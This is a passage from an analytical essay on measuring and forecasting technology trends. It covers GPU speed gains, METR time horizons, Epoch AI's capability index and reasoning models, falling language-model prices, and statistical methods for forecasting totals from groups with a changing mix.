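Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, reports a later version from a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally: a 1,000-fold gain in ten years in the speed at which a single GPU runs AI models. Dally divided this gain into four parts:

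| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Simpler number formats | 16 |
| More complex instructions, including those for tensor cores | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

The chip speed series in NVIDIA's slides *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) starts with a 2012 chip's FP32 speed and ends with the H100's 8-bit speed with sparsity. Lower-precision formats and sparsity together contributed a factor of 32, or half of the growth in orders of magnitude. Without them, speed grew about 31-fold, or 41% a year, mostly because of new instructions.

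A 2024 version compares the P100's 19 trillion FP16 operations per second in 2016 with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity in 2024, which implies growth of 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this mixes precisions and uses only five chips or generations. Their rule of thumb is that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4. Sparsity accounts for another factor of 2. Dividing by 8 leaves a gain of about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still includes the effect of adding tensor cores, which the P100 didn't have.

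Nvidia argues that customers can use the lower-precision formats. If a model gives equally good answers with 4-bit numbers, its owner gets the full speedup, and the FP16 trend understates the benefit. Dally expects Huang's law to continue and sees room for still simpler number formats and more sparsity. But by the same rule of thumb, shorter formats could add at most another factor of 4, even if models still worked, because only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Huang's law therefore describes the past rise in Nvidia's peak speeds reasonably well but is a poor basis for extrapolation.

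| Series | Growth a year | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, each format separately | 36% | How fast do chips improve at one kind of arithmetic? |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest core | 62% | How much faster did 16-bit work on Nvidia's datacenter chips become, including the switch to tensor cores? |
| Huang's law, lowest precision | 138% | How much did peak speed rise for a user who adopted every new format and sparsity? |

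A fourth option is to multiply speed by the number of bits, as Epoch AI's chip-purchase series does, but this doesn't always cancel the gain from lower precision. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is about three times as fast in a 4-bit format as in an 8-bit one, so its score is over 50% higher with 4-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts the closely related GB300 at roughly 200 times the P100's performance, which appears to rely on the 4-bit speed. In FP16, the ratio is about 120 to 130.

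### Checking a chip trend

A reader should first check which classes of chip are in the data and whether their shares changed over time. Consumer cards often have better FP32 price-performance than machine-learning chips, but they are much less suitable for large training runs, which need fast links between chips. The H100's own links carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard connection. A trend driven by consumer cards may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of training a large model. Within a class, the reader should look for subgroups, such as chips with few FP64 units, and check which one the next product is likely to fall into.

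To check for changes in format, it helps to list the number of bits, the type of core and the use of sparsity for the first and last chips in the series. If they differ, the reader can divide out the known gains, as in the Huang's law calculation above, and see how much growth is left. A label such as "FP16" isn't enough, because it can refer to ordinary cores in early years and tensor cores in later ones.

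Trends in the price of computing depend on which prices are used. AI Impacts found that FP32 computing became ten times cheaper in about 12.5 years by release prices, but in about 17 years by the prices at which online sellers offered the cards. Different start dates explained only part of the difference. Datacenter chips are even harder to price, because large buyers negotiate privately. Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of their chips out of the per-dollar trends because they had no price for them.

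Analysts also disagree about what the price should include. For one comparison of leading chips, Epoch AI divided the full cost of an eight-GPU server by eight, so each chip's price includes a share of the server and its connections. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 performance per dollar grew 31% a year in current dollars, almost the same as the 30% they quote from Epoch AI, which adjusts for inflation. If inflation averaged 2.5%, the Del Sozzo rate would be about 35% in constant dollars.

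A trend line fitted to chip models gives a rarely sold card as much weight as a bestseller. It also counts a design once for each listed variant, which gives extra weight to that design's generation. Del Sozzo and colleagues list six versions of Nvidia's K40, including the K40c and K40d, which Epoch AI's 2022 study treated as a single model because their specifications were essentially identical.

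Weighting by sales avoids both problems, but the resulting trend also includes buyers' move to better chips. When it launched its hardware database, Epoch AI reported that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. The headline figure in its *Trends in AI* (2026) is now 49% a year, from the chip-purchase series. Because the newer figure includes that move and covers a shorter period, the difference between the two does not by itself show that chip progress sped up.

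## Language-model capability and price trends that mix models and tasks

A trend line for language-model capability or price can mix different kinds of models, whose shares change as new models are released. The score on the vertical axis can also combine different kinds of tasks, whose shares change only when evaluators change the test.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, expresses capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. It is not the time the model itself spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

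1. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times, with tools.
3. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success *p* against the human time *t*.

The curve is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*), so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). On METR's original tasks *β* averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by almost half, and a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

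METR's trend line includes only models that had a longer time horizon than every earlier model. METR also doesn't test every leading model. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

In 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also gives a figure of four months. Over five years, the horizon would grow about 380-fold if it doubled every seven months and about 33,000-fold if it doubled every four.

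The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At four months per doubling, that interval covers 14 months of progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but some variations moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested bias could still change the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the human times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easier tasks.

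### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. METR estimated both *α* and *β* for benchmarks with scores for single tasks or difficulty levels. For those with only an overall score, it assumed *β* was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. It used a different method for Tesla's self-driving software.

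| Domain | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, science questions and math contests | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

The last row is empty because longer videos were barely harder for the models. In the other domains, METR found exponential or slightly faster growth, but it describes each result as noisy. The slope of the trend also depends on the assumed *β*. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true *β* is well above 0.6, so using 0.6 made the trend too steep.

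These are separate lines, so a changing mix of tasks can't distort them, but it could distort a single line for "AI in general". Suppose an analyst averages log horizons over a set of tasks, and computer-use tasks, which have horizons 50 times shorter, grow from 10% to 30% of the set between two editions of the test. This shift alone lowers the average by 0.34 orders of magnitude, which would hide about four and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time. METR avoids this within an edition by giving every model the same tasks, and it publishes its 2025 and 2026 editions as separate series.

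METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it was using in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the November update to the task suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse where success depends on judgment; for example, METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. Joining old models' scores on the old tasks to new models' scores on the new ones would therefore mix progress with a change in the tasks.

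Even with a fixed suite, the relevant tasks change as models improve, because a model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth between them probably came from this easier range. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute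 that the horizon has grown exponentially.

The choice of tasks matters even more when forecasting real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. If the gap stayed at 33 times and horizons doubled every four months, a forecast would be delayed by about 20 months, but Naam finds that the gap has been growing. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the inferred horizons are extrapolations.

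### Reasoning models and the acceleration since 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Measured capability began to grow faster at around the same time. This may be because models of one kind began to improve faster or because a better kind replaced them.

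Epoch AI studies capability trends with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Trends are in points per year rather than orders of magnitude because the scale isn't a count of anything, but the earlier formulas for splitting a slope apply unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It tested each curve by fitting it to the earlier models, measuring its error in predicting models released over the next six months, then adding one more model and repeating. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall, with a one-off jump between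 the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several curves that simply accelerate did nearly as well. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best.

Epoch AI repeated the analysis using only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the conclusions held. This check is useful because a release's name doesn't depend on its score.

With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI put growth in the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Each line includes only models that set a record for their kind. Applying the earlier formula to the published scores gives this split:

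| | Non-reasoning | Reasoning | Line through the two averages | All models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record models | 10 | 13 | | 23 |
| Points a year | 6.4 | 14.2 | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| Share of the weight | 22% | 24% | 54% | |

The weighted average of the two group slopes is 10.5 points a year, so the changing mix accounts for about 3.5 points of the pooled slope of 14.1. The pooled slope happens to be almost the same as the slope for reasoning models. For the end of 2026, the pooled line gives a score of 168.2 and the reasoning line 169.9, a difference of about six weeks' progress. An analyst who removed the composition effect by fitting parallel lines to the two groups would get a slope of 10.5 points a year, and a worse forecast than an analyst who ignored the groups.

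### How solid is the split?

Epoch AI's labels for reasoning and non-reasoning models depend partly on release date. It counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, except for seven listed models, and every later model as reasoning. The two kinds therefore overlap for less than six months. The reasoning trend line is about 5 points above the non-reasoning line at the start of the overlap and 8 points above it at the end.

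Pairs of related models give some support for a real gap. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it and released within a month, scores 139.7. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scores only 1 point above the December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Paired models may also differ in more than reasoning training, as Epoch AI notes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

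The low slope for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4. The best score among these models rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the following year. Without GPT-4, their slope is 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4. Dropping the first reasoning model changes the slope for reasoning models only from 14.2 to 13.9. GPT-4's long lead was real, so it belongs in the data, but non-reasoning models had also sped up by 2024, so the arrival of reasoning models can't explain all of the acceleration.

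An earlier analysis by Epoch AI seems to point the same way, but only weakly. Epoch AI fitted the ECI with one change of slope, which fell in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and reported that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The two lines from the later analysis, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, so a fit that allows no jump would place the change too early even if it came entirely from the models released in September 2024.

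Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, provides better evidence that reasoning training is a separate source of progress. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning raised Anthropic's models substantially on measures such as the ECI but hardly changed their loss. It also seems possible for loss to fall faster without faster gains on the ECI. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching break in the ECI. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models also differ in how well they use long outputs. If so, the ECI can rise in a straight line while the source of the gains changes.

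The measures may also share a flaw. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that benchmarks and models influence each other, so the acceleration in both the ECI and METR's horizon may be a shared artefact rather than two independent confirmations. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that sped up consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. An index with more tasks that need judgment might show less acceleration for the same models.

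### A new class at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress on an Anthropic version of the ECI had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). During that period, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a class of models above its Opus class. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph by class, allowing for a jump when Mythos arrived, and found that the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. On that reading, the new class accounts for roughly a third of the reported acceleration.

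Model class does not explain the rest of the acceleration. In dprkay's fit, the Opus models rose by nearly 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for Mythos, and dprkay suggests that Opus may be catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. dprkay also had to guess the class of an unreleased model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval for the acceleration as about 1.3x to 3x, which includes both 1.63x and 1.9x.

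### Why a forecaster may want to keep the shift

A forecast of the best model available on a future date, like a forecast of the computing power that buyers will get, should include a real shift to a better kind of system. A trend that excluded reasoning models would describe a kind of model that no longer sets records.

The shift to reasoning models is even easier to keep in forecasts from 2026 onward, because it is over. Every record since o1-mini belongs to a reasoning model, so none of the 14 points a year in the reasoning models' trend line comes from replacing the older kind of model. The jump between the two kinds added about 5 points, or four months of progress at the new rate. The past trend includes only one such jump, so a forecaster who expects another new method of similar importance can add a second, but needs a reason for its timing and size.

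### Prices for a fixed level of performance

Estimates vary most for prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites one study that found the price of a given level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another that found it fell 24.5-fold on one math benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. Epoch AI currently estimates 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance.

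Many estimates use the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies charge. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The difference matters for reasoning models because they can write many more tokens. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many, the user pays five times as much.

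Their data run from April 2024 to October 2025. For GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they have 138 prices for 93 models. For each benchmark, they fitted

ln(cost) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) + *β*₂*t* + error

where *q* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, so *β*₂ is the change in log cost at equal performance.

Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. Costs in this sample fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Including all models reduces that yearly factor by almost half. They suggest that developers of the excluded models had other goals, such as speed. But the rule also selects on the outcome, since it drops an expensive late model and keeps an equally expensive early one, which makes the measured decline steeper. The researchers also excluded price increases, because these usually occurred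 when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model.

They then separated the causes in two steps. First, they used the price trend for open-weight models, whose parameters are public. Anyone can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware, and the trend therefore leaves out most of the effect of falling profit margins. Second, they divided that trend by the improvement in hardware prices, 1.3x a year, which left a factor of about 3 a year that they attribute to better algorithms. The hardware figure has little effect on this result, since using 1.5x instead would lower it by only 13%. The assumption about margins matters more, and nobody has tested it directly.

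An average rate hides large differences by performance level. For models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores, the lowest cost fell 31-fold a year, while in the lowest range it fell 1.7-fold. Over two years, these rates compound to almost 1,000-fold and 3-fold, whereas an average of 7-fold a year would give 49-fold for both. The fastest rates are also the least safe to extrapolate, because models reached the highest scores only recently. The data for those scores cover only the period just after the first, expensive model arrived, when cheaper rivals have the most room to undercut it.

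The average cost of running GPQA-Diamond rose, and that of SWE-bench Verified, a software test, stayed roughly flat, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell. Newer models score higher, and the higher-scoring models cost more to run because they are larger and write more. In the formula for omitted-variable bias, performance is the omitted variable. If costs fall 3-fold a year at equal performance and the average stays flat, the move to better models must be raising costs 3-fold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. An evaluator budgeting for next year's tests needs the trend in average cost, while a company with a fixed task needs the trend at its level of performance.

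### Which cases are composition effects

Different slopes alone don't make a composition effect, which needs a pooled trend and a changing mix.

| Trend | Composition effect? |
| --- | --- |
| METR's horizons by domain | No. The slopes differ, but METR fits each domain separately. |
| METR's software horizon from 2 to 30 minutes | No. The scale is uneven, and every model faces the same tasks. |
| One ECI line through both kinds of model | Yes, about 3.5 of 14.1 points a year. The slope for non-reasoning models is uncertain. |
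| Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | Possibly about a third of the acceleration, if Mythos brought a jump. |
| Cost at a fixed score, falling 1.7-fold to 31-fold a year | No. These are different slopes at different levels. |
| Average cost of running a benchmark | Yes, and strong enough to cancel or reverse the fall in cost at equal performance. |

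## Forecasting from separate trends and a changing mix

An analyst who has measured each group's trend and the changes in the mix can forecast from them in four steps:

1. Project each group, using its own slope or a partially pooled one.
2. Project the mix, within limits.
3. Combine the two in the units the question uses.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible slopes and mixes, and report the spread of the results.

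If the trends already describe totals, such as all the computing power sold in each segment, the mix can be calculated from them, and projecting it separately would count the shift twice. Most plots of chips or AI models show individual systems, so a forecast based on them needs a separate projection of the mix.

How to combine the groups depends on what is being forecast. A forecast of a total adds the groups in ordinary units, while a forecast of the typical system averages their log levels, weighted by share. A forecast of the best system takes the highest value and has to allow for chance. If two groups have the same central forecast and independent errors of 0.4 OOMs, the better of the two will on average be about 1.7 times that forecast.

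### Projecting each group

Groups often share most of their trend. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) forecast the cost of solar and wind power for individual countries. For solar costs other than the panels, such as installation and permits, they project the global average and assume that each country's gap from it shrinks over time. About 85% of the gap, measured in logs, remains from one year to the next, so a country 50% above the average would be about 20% above it after five years. They use the same model for every country because separate models, each fitted to one country's few data points, would mostly capture noise.

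The apparent rise in the global average capacity factor, which is how much electricity a plant generates for its size, is mainly a composition effect caused by new countries entering the data. Baumgärtner and Farmer found no significant long-term trend within countries, so they hold each country's capacity factor constant.

### Why the mix needs limits

Suppose a new kind of chip goes from 10% of sales to 30% in two years. A straight line through those shares reaches 100% seven years later and then passes it, which is impossible. An analyst can instead extend the trend in the odds, meaning the new kind's share divided by the old kind's. The odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, or 3.9-fold, in two years. At that rate the new kind's share would be 62% after two more years, 86% after four and 96% after six, and it would never pass 100%.

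The odds follow this pattern exactly if sales of both kinds grow at constant rates. But the method assumes that the new kind will eventually take the whole market. If some buyers will never switch, its share will level off below 100%, and early data give little idea of where.

To forecast how many AI models will exceed a given compute threshold, Epoch AI separately projects investment in the largest training run, the total number of models per year, and the number of models close to the largest. It varies all three to produce a conservative and an aggressive scenario. Separate projections make the assumptions easier to check than a single line extended through past counts does.

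Catching up also ends when a group reaches the leaders, as language models did around 2020. From then on, the forecast should use the slope of the leaders' trend line unless there is a reason to expect the group to pull ahead.

Other limits come from outside the data. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind capacity kept growing at current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Budgets also limit growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and that this spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending kept growing at that rate for three more years, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year. Anyone adding up company trends should check whether investors could fund the total.

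### A total with one fast-growing segment

Suppose a market has a segment of 90 units that grows 1.2x a year and a segment of 10 units that grows 2x a year. After one year they have 108 and 20 units, so the total has grown 1.28x.

| Year | Slow segment | Fast segment | Total | Fast segment's share | Growth over the next year | Total at a constant 1.28x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
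| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% | 1.28x | 100 |
| 5 | 224 | 320 | 544 | 59% | 1.67x | 344 |
| 10 | 557 | 10,240 | 10,797 | 95% | 1.96x | 1,181 |

By year 10 the total is about 10,800, nine times what the first year's growth rate would give. As with world population, the total's growth rate rises only because the fastest-growing part makes up a growing share of it.

Past totals would have shown almost no sign that growth would speed up. If both segments had been growing at these rates for the ten years before year 0, the total would have grown 1.21x a year, and its log plot would have looked almost straight. Extending that rate would give about 690 units in year 10.

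The forecast also depends heavily on how long the doubling lasts. If the fast segment slows to 1.2x after year 5, the total in year 10 is about 1,350, an eighth of the figure in the table.

A completed shift between kinds of system has the opposite effect. In the earlier example where group B fully replaced group A over five years, growth fell back once the replacement was complete, so extending the past trend made the forecast far too high. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst has to check whether the groups differ in level or in growth rate. A difference in level raises growth only while the mix is changing, but a difference in growth rate raises it for as long as the faster group stays faster.

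When parts of a cost fall at different constant rates, the slowest-falling part becomes a larger share of the total, so the total falls more slowly over time. Suppose a cost of 100 has two equal parts, one falling 4% a year and the other constant. The total falls 2% in the first year, and extending that rate for 25 years gives 60. The actual total after 25 years is 68, and it can never fall below 50.

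Baumgärtner and Farmer found this pattern in wind power. Turbine costs have fallen about 4% a year, but the other investment costs, such as installation, haven't fallen. For solar power, both parts of the cost have fallen about 12% a year. They therefore forecast that solar power will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and still be getting cheaper, while wind power will cost $43 and be approaching a floor of about $35. They suggest that larger turbines are cheaper for the power they produce but harder to install. If someone finds an easier way to install them, the floor will be lower.

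### Carrying the uncertainty into the total

In the two-segment example, suppose the slow segment could grow from 1.1x to 1.3x a year and the fast one from 1.6x to 2.4x. Varying only the slow segment's rate gives a total in year 10 of between about 10,500 and 11,500, while varying only the fast segment's rate gives a total of between about 1,700 and 64,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the fast segment, which began as a tenth of the market, and new segments often have the least data.

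Adding the endpoints of the groups' intervals gives the wrong interval for the total. If two groups have independent, normally distributed forecasts with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, each has a 95th percentile of 133. These add up to 266, but the 95th percentile of the total is 247, because both groups are unlikely to be high at once. Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, measured this problem in Australian tourism data. They calculated the national 95th percentile both from the distribution of the total and by combining separate percentiles. When they built the total up from the lowest-level forecasts, the median difference between the two results was 1.6 times the width of the 90% interval.

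Averages can be added, but multiplying them gives the average of the product only when the quantities are uncorrelated. Hu and Kang give two equally likely scenarios, one with a labour force of 100 and 10% unemployment and the other with a labour force of 200 and 20% unemployment. The average number of unemployed people is 25, but the average rate times the average labour force is only 22.5. An analyst makes the same error by multiplying an average forecast of spending by an average forecast of performance per dollar when both are likely to be high in the same scenarios.

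A simulation avoids both problems. Each run draws a slope for every group and a path for the mix, then calculates the total. The analyst reads the percentiles from the totals across all runs. Anything that would affect several groups, such as a chip shortage, should affect all of those groups in the same run.

### Testing the choice of group on the past

An analyst choosing between a narrow group and a broad one can check how well each group's trend would have predicted later systems. Epoch AI did this for training compute, starting from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP and came out in late May 2020. The table projects forward from GPT-3 at the two growth rates found in data up to June 2020, 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. The last row adds Epoch AI's later estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

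| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Forecast at 3.2x a year | Forecast at 6.9x a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 |

The notable-model growth rate predicts less than half of GPT-4's estimated compute, and the frontier rate predicts more than three times the estimate. The 90% interval for the notable-model rate implies 5 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the interval for the frontier rate implies 4 × 10^25 to 1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two ranges. These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the growth rates, not how far a single model can be from its trend.

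Epoch AI considers a projection using growth rates from 3x to 7x a year reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. But the projections at the lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of about ten by March 2023, so this isn't a demanding test. Epoch AI's later estimate of 4–5x a year does much better, giving 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, but this isn't a fair test because the estimate uses data up to May 2024, which include both models.

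This exercise shows that in 2020 the choice of group mattered more than the statistical uncertainty in either slope. It can't show which group is better in general. The frontier rate may have failed because its period included the fast growth before 2018. All three rows start from GPT-3, so if GPT-3 was unusually large or small for its date, every forecast in the table is off by the same factor.

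A better test repeats the exercise from many starting dates, using only the data and group definitions available at each date, and measures the errors in OOMs. Baumgärtner and Farmer did something similar for countries' distances from the global average cost, fitting their model to five-year windows and checking it on later years. They didn't try this for the global trends, because a test on two short series would have been meaningless. Technology forecasters often have the same problem. Nine years of tests contain only three separate three-year periods. If two groups were equally good, one picked in advance would still win all three one time in eight.

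### The case for forecasting the total directly

In their 1960 paper *Is Aggregation Necessarily Bad?*, the economists Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches challenged the belief that more detailed data always give better results. They presented two cases in which an equation for a total explained more than the equations for its parts, as Zellner (2009) recounts in *On the questionable virtue of aggregation*.

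One reason is that errors in the parts can cancel. *The Variances of Regression Coefficient Estimates Using Aggregate Data* (Welsch and Kuh, 1974) builds on what Grunfeld and Griliches called synchronization. Suppose the explanatory variables of *N* groups have equal variance and an average correlation of *r*. Adding up the groups multiplies the variance of the explanatory variable by *N*[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*], but the variance of independent errors by only *N*. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the explanatory variable grows 5.5 times as much as that of the errors. In a trend line, the explanatory variable is the date, which is the same for every group, so the correlation is 1 and the ratio rises to 10.

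The benefit is much smaller if one segment dominates. If one of two segments makes up 90% of the total and both have the same percentage error, the total's percentage error is still 91% as large as theirs. Welsch and Kuh point out that companies usually differ greatly in size, which limits how much aggregation can help.

Errors also partly cancel when a forecaster adds up separate forecasts, and Henri Theil used this in 1954 as an argument for forecasting the parts. If an analyst fits straight lines in ordinary units to groups with the same dates, their sum is exactly the line fitted to the total. Forecasting the parts and forecasting the total give different results when the lines are straight on a log plot, when the mix changes, or when the analyst chooses different models for different groups.

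A small segment with a badly estimated log slope can make the forecast total very wrong. A standard error of 0.05 OOMs a year for the fast segment becomes 0.5 OOMs after ten years, or a factor of about 3. An error of that size would add about 22,000 units to the total if it were an overestimate, but remove only about 7,000 if it were an underestimate. Partial pooling reduces this risk if the segment's fast growth is noise, but it makes the forecast too low if the growth is real.

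### What later studies found

Economists have mostly studied this question using inflation and output. Hendry and Hubrich (2006), in *Forecasting Economic Aggregates by Disaggregates*, show that information about the parts can't make a forecast worse if the forecaster knows the true process. In practice forecasters have to estimate the process, and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Nonlinear Aggregates and Aggregates with Time-varying Weights*, notes that estimation errors can make a forecast that uses the parts less accurate than one that doesn't. He also finds that the advantage of using the parts disappears at long horizons for quantities that fluctuate around a fixed level. It can persist for quantities that drift without returning to a fixed level, and most technology trends are closer to this second kind.

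Even when groups clearly differ, modelling them separately may make little difference to the accuracy of a forecast. In *Econometric Analysis of Aggregation in the Context of Linear Prediction Models*, Pesaran, Pierse and Kumar (1989) studied the demand for labour in 40 British industries. They firmly rejected the hypothesis of "perfect aggregation", under which combining the industries would lose nothing, but the separate and combined models differed only marginally on their measure of predictive accuracy.

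Brüggemann and Lütkepohl (2011), in *Forecasting Contemporaneous Aggregates with Stochastic Aggregation Weights*, tested something close to the procedure in this section. They forecast each part's growth and weight separately, then combined the forecasts. For the money stock of Germany, France and Italy, one of their two rules for choosing models gave a typical error a year ahead that was 2–5% lower than when forecasting the total directly. For the combined output of the United States, Canada and Mexico, the error was 2–8% lower in tests ending in 2007. When the tests included the recession that followed, the error ranged from 2% lower to 2% higher.

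*Weigh(t)ing the basket* (Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol, 2020) compared forecasting total euro-area inflation directly with adding up forecasts of its parts, up to three years ahead. The central forecasts from both approaches were about equally accurate, but forecasting the total directly usually gave better probability distributions. The paper cites other studies in which adding up the parts gave better distributions.

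All these studies cover economies in which growth rates differ by a few percentage points and weights change slowly, so they probably understate how much separate forecasts help when one segment doubles every year and another grows 20%.

### Using both kinds of information

Hendry and Hubrich propose forecasting the total directly, with a model that includes data on its parts. In the two-segment example, the total's growth factor over the next year is exactly 1.2 + 0.8 × the fast segment's current share. An analyst could estimate that relation from past totals and shares without fitting a trend to either segment, but would have to project the share to forecast more than a year ahead.

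Forecasters can also forecast the groups and the total separately, then adjust the results until they agree, which statisticians call reconciliation. In an example from Hu and Kang, two stores have expected sales of 40 and 60, but the required total is 85. One method divides the excess of 15 in proportion to the forecasts' variances, 400 and 100, giving 28 and 57. Other methods with the same total put the first store anywhere from 27.5 to 51, so agreement with the total doesn't make the group forecasts right. Reconciliation often improves accuracy, but Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, point out that it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from making the numbers agree and how much from combining the information behind them.

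Choosing between forecasting each group separately and forecasting the total directly is mostly a trade-off between bias and noise. According to *Comparisons of aggregate variable forecasts using aggregate and disaggregate models*, differences between groups bias a direct forecast of the total, while errors in the data and the models make group forecasts noisier.

| | Forecast the groups separately | Forecast the total directly |
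| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rates | Clearly different | Similar, or too uncertain to tell apart |
| Mix | Changing in a way the analyst can project | Stable, or changing erratically |
| Group data | Long and reliable series | Few points, gaps or changing labels |
| Horizon | Long enough for the mix to change a lot | Short |
| Question | About one group, or about a different future mix | About the total only |

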